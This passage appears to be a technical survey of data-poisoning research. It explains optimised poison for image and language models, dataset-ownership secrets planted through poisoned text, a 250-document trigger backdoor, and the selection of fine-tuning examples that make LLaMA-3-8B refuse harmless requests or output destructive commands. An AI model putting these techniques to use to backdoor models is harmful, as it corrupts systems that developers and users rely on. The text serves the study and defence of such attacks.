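The attack on CIFAR-10 used small images and a network that trains quickly. On ImageNet, every update to the poison would require several complete training runs on more than a million images. REPLAY solves the memory problem at that scale, but the attacker still has to do all of that computation. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the damage done by a fixed share of poison changed with dataset size in targeted attacks, and the same might be true here.

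The attacker in the experiment knew the rest of the training data. The result on the standard victim shows that the poison can still work when training differs somewhat, but one test cannot show how it would perform against an unknown architecture, a long training schedule or heavy data augmentation. Developers may also change several of these at once.

It is also unclear how much of the poison filtering would remove. The 2025 experiment kept pixels within their valid range but did not require the images to look natural or the labels to look correct, so a person or an automated filter might find many of the poisoned images. Lu and colleagues found that keeping pixels valid can make the SEVER filter less effective, but it is unknown whether the same holds for poison made with metagradients.

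An exact gradient also doesn't guarantee the best attack. In the straight-line example, training responds very steadily near x = −2. If the attacker moves x to −2.1 and then to −2.2, the slope falls from 0.778 to 0.755 and then 0.732, which gives a perfect metasmoothness score of 1. Yet exact gradient ascent from that point ends at x = −3, where the damage is a quarter of what the attacker could achieve at x = 3. Smooth training removes the small local maxima that trap a search, but larger ones remain. The loss of 14 points is therefore a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do to that network with 1,000 images, and nobody has calculated the maximum.

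## Optimised poison text for language models

An attacker cannot adjust a word by a small amount the way they can adjust a pixel's brightness. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A hypergradient gives the direction in which to change those numbers, but the changed embedding almost never matches a real token. Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about 10¹²⁰¹ 256-token passages.

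The second obstacle is the compute needed for training. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) needed 128 GPU-hours to pretrain a fairly small language model (1.4 billion parameters) on 10 billion tokens. An attack that computed 100 exact hypergradients, each requiring at least as much compute as three training runs, would take more than 38,000 GPU-hours. Bouaziz and colleagues instead used gradient matching, which needs only one trained surrogate.

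### A secret missing from the training data

*Winter Soldier* proposes that dataset owners use poisoning to prove that somebody trained a model on their data. Before releasing the data, the owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. The owner then adds poison that teaches any model trained on the data to answer the prompt with the response. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data, so preventing the model from repeating its training text does not block the response.

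As in gradient matching for images, the owner looks for passages whose training gradient on a frozen surrogate model has a high cosine similarity to the secret's gradient.

To make this search differentiable, Bouaziz and colleagues replace each token with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. For position i in the passage, the distribution is

πᵢ = softmax((Ψᵢ + Gᵢ) / T),

where Ψᵢ contains one adjustable score per token, Gᵢ is random noise, T is a constant called the temperature, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The surrogate receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by πᵢ. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the owner can follow the gradient. A passage of 256 tokens has about 12.6 million scores. When the search ends, the owner draws a token for each position from the optimised distribution and converts the tokens to text.

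The noise matters because an average of token embeddings can have a lower loss than any real token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings −1, 0 and 2, and the attacker's loss is (e − 0.5)² for an embedding e. An equal mixture of the first and third tokens has an average embedding of 0.5 and a loss of zero. But a token drawn from that mixture has a loss of 2.25 whichever it is, while the middle token has a loss of only 0.25. With noise and a low temperature, each πᵢ lies close to a single token, which varies from draw to draw. The mixture then has a high average loss, so the search favours the middle token. This reduces the gap between the relaxed problem and real text but does not remove it.

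### Results and the detection test

The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The surrogates trained on 20 billion tokens, or 100 billion for the smallest size. The victims started from different random parameters and trained on 5 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest size, so each surrogate needed more training than the model it stood in for. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The number and length of the poison passages vary between parts of the paper, from 32 passages of 512 tokens per secret to 128 passages of 64 tokens. The researchers repeated the passages to reach the intended share.

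To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most likely predictions. The response is random, so if the model never saw the poison, each token has an ℓ/V chance of being a hit, where V is the vocabulary size. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact p-value, the probability of getting at least as many hits by chance. The owner needs only the model's top predictions, not its full output probabilities.

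With four secrets and responses of five tokens each, the p-value for the 1.4-billion-parameter model was about 10⁻⁵⁵, which is what 17 hits out of 20 would give at ℓ = 19. Accuracy on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

The p-value can be tiny even if the model did not learn every secret. The results below are for ℓ = 10, with a victim model of 135 million parameters and single-token responses. The last column follows from the binomial formula.

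| Surrogate's parameters | p-value | Secrets detected |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 of 4 |
| 360 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 of 4 |

Bouaziz and co-authors conclude that poison transfers between model sizes and that larger surrogates make better poison. The second conclusion depends on one extra success, out of four secrets, in each row of results. They also found larger victim models easier to poison, but the largest was trained on twice as many tokens, so the same share of poison gave it twice as many poisoned tokens.

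Inserting the secret directly into the training data worked better than the optimised poison, so the optimisation is useful only because the owner wants to keep the secret out of the data. The poison itself is not hidden, because it reads as garbled English and a standard text-quality classifier marked every passage as low quality. The experiments did not test whether the secret survives later fine-tuning. The owner must also know the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many studies of data poisoning similarly assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

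### Editing existing documents

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) altered existing training examples using the inverse Hessian, which gradient matching leaves out. They approximated the inverse Hessian with a refinement of KFAC.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers changed 100 of 45,000 images to make a small network give a test image a chosen label. The chosen label was the network's top prediction in 37% of 2,000 attempts, up from 10%. However, the network retrained on the altered images for only the last of its ten epochs, and the effect generally shrank with longer retraining.

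The language experiment used a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Rosser and colleagues replaced each token in 100 stories with a probability distribution over tokens, adjusted the distributions along the gradient, and then took the most likely token at each position, which changed about a tenth of the text. After they repeated the last 1,000 training steps, the model gave the chosen animal word a higher probability, but the ranking of the words changed at only about 0.1% of positions.

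In another test, on a simple cipher, the researchers added their changes directly to the embeddings, so they never had to produce real text. The model still preferred the correct answer by a wide margin, which suggests that discrete tokens are not the only reason for such weak results. The hypergradient may also contribute. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

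### 250 documents made without gradients

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used no optimisation to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. These 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

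Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if putting the trigger before the model's output raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by at least 50. In models poisoned with 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200. In further tests, a backdoor that switches the output from English to German also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Continued training on clean data gradually weakened this backdoor.

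Optimisation still has a purpose despite these results, because the two attacks solve different problems. The 250 documents openly demonstrate the behaviour, and almost any gibberish counts as success. *Winter Soldier* needs particular tokens in reply to a prompt that the model has never seen. The amounts of poison are similar, with 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents and at most 500,000 in *Winter Soldier* for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. However, the success rates can't be compared directly, because one attack is measured by a rise in perplexity and the other by a hit among the top 20 predictions. *Winter Soldier* includes a fairer comparison, in which inserting the same secret directly worked better than optimised poison. An attacker who can show the behaviour openly may therefore have little need for gradients, but one who must hide it cannot use direct insertion.

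Nor does the figure of 250 show how few documents a better-chosen set would need.

### Choosing which examples to poison

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of poisoned examples matters during fine-tuning, which is short enough to repeat many times. They kept the number of examples fixed and varied which ones went into the training set of LLaMA-3-8B. Their method trains a small model to predict how well a whole set of poisoned examples will work, uses it to rank huge numbers of sets, and tests only the most promising by fine-tuning. The table gives attack success for each search method, limited to 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

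| Selection method | Refuse harmless requests | Output a destructive command | Agree to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Best random set | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Best influence-based method | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| Learned predictor of whole sets | 72% | 92% | 67% |

The influence-based method estimates each example's effect separately and adds up the scores, so it misses interactions between examples. In the refusal task, a set built one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had a success rate of 0%.

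Searching more candidates for high influence scores could weaken the attack, because the search optimised estimated damage rather than actual damage. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the candidate pool from 900 to 50,000 on a smaller model, the best influence scores rose but attack success fell from 36% to 16%.

They deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples that had a noticeable effect, between two and five, and the choice probably matters less when there are many poisoned examples. The amount of clean data also mattered more at this scale than in the pretraining study. Doubling it reduced the attack's success rate to zero when every training step used the full dataset, although some runs with ordinary small batches still reached 71%.

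### How damage grows with the poison rate

A backdoor can succeed without making a model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied the second effect. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their ε is the share of all training tokens that are poisoned, and it was larger than in most backdoor studies. The poison taught the models to answer a trigger with gibberish or French. In both cases the damage roughly followed a power law,

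Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where the exponent a was not a whole number.

This is surprising, because a smooth training problem should give a = 2. By implicit differentiation, poison with a small weight ε moves the trained parameters by about −εH⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian and g is the poison's gradient minus the clean data's. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a shift proportional to ε raises it in proportion to ε². In the straight-line example, giving the poisoning point (3, −1) a weight of 0.01 gives a validation loss of 0.00028. Doubling the weight raises the loss to 0.00107, almost four times as much.

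Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents from a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner clips examples at a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more of that information but lets each poisoned example pull harder, and the theory assumes that the learner picks the best τ for the poison rate. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare, the damage depends on how much data there is per parameter:

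- With a fixed ratio of data to parameters, the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). A poisoned example can dominate a parameter that few clean examples inform.
- With far more data than parameters, it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q), because clean examples dilute the poison everywhere.

For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. Simulations of the regression model matched both predictions.

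The link to language models is much less certain. Halder and co-authors argue that limited training time acts like the threshold, because the parameters have not yet moved far in the flattest directions of the loss. They treat the loss as quadratic near a late stage of training, and assume that it has an unusually large number of nearly flat directions and that training stops at about the time two competing effects balance. They found evidence of the flat directions in a 168-million-parameter model, but the stopping time remains an assumption.

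The measured exponent and the constant C also changed during training, and both were higher for larger models by the end of planned training. A higher C means more damage at large poison rates, but a higher exponent means damage falls faster as the rate shrinks, so larger models are not necessarily more vulnerable at every rate. Part of the trend may come from training length, since the largest model's listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is about twice what the study's formula gives. Halder and colleagues caution that the law may not extend to very small poison rates, so it cannot predict the damage from 250 documents among 260 billion tokens.

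### Exact hypergradients for language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed a full hypergradient through the pretraining of a large language model to poison it. The closest work is by Thrush and colleagues, who built a generator of paraphrased articles and mention poisoning only as a risk. They computed exact hypergradients through 96 steps of further training for GPT-2, but only one step for the larger Llama 3.2, because of the computation required.

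Their method also avoids the problem of discrete tokens. It computes the hypergradient with respect to each article's weight in the training loss, which is continuous, so the generator can write real text from the start. With Llama 3.2 as the model being trained, rewards based on these hypergradients trained the generator to write in another language and to produce a particular string of 32 characters, although its instructions mentioned neither. But the method needs a lot of text. Each update for GPT-2 used 98,304 generated articles.
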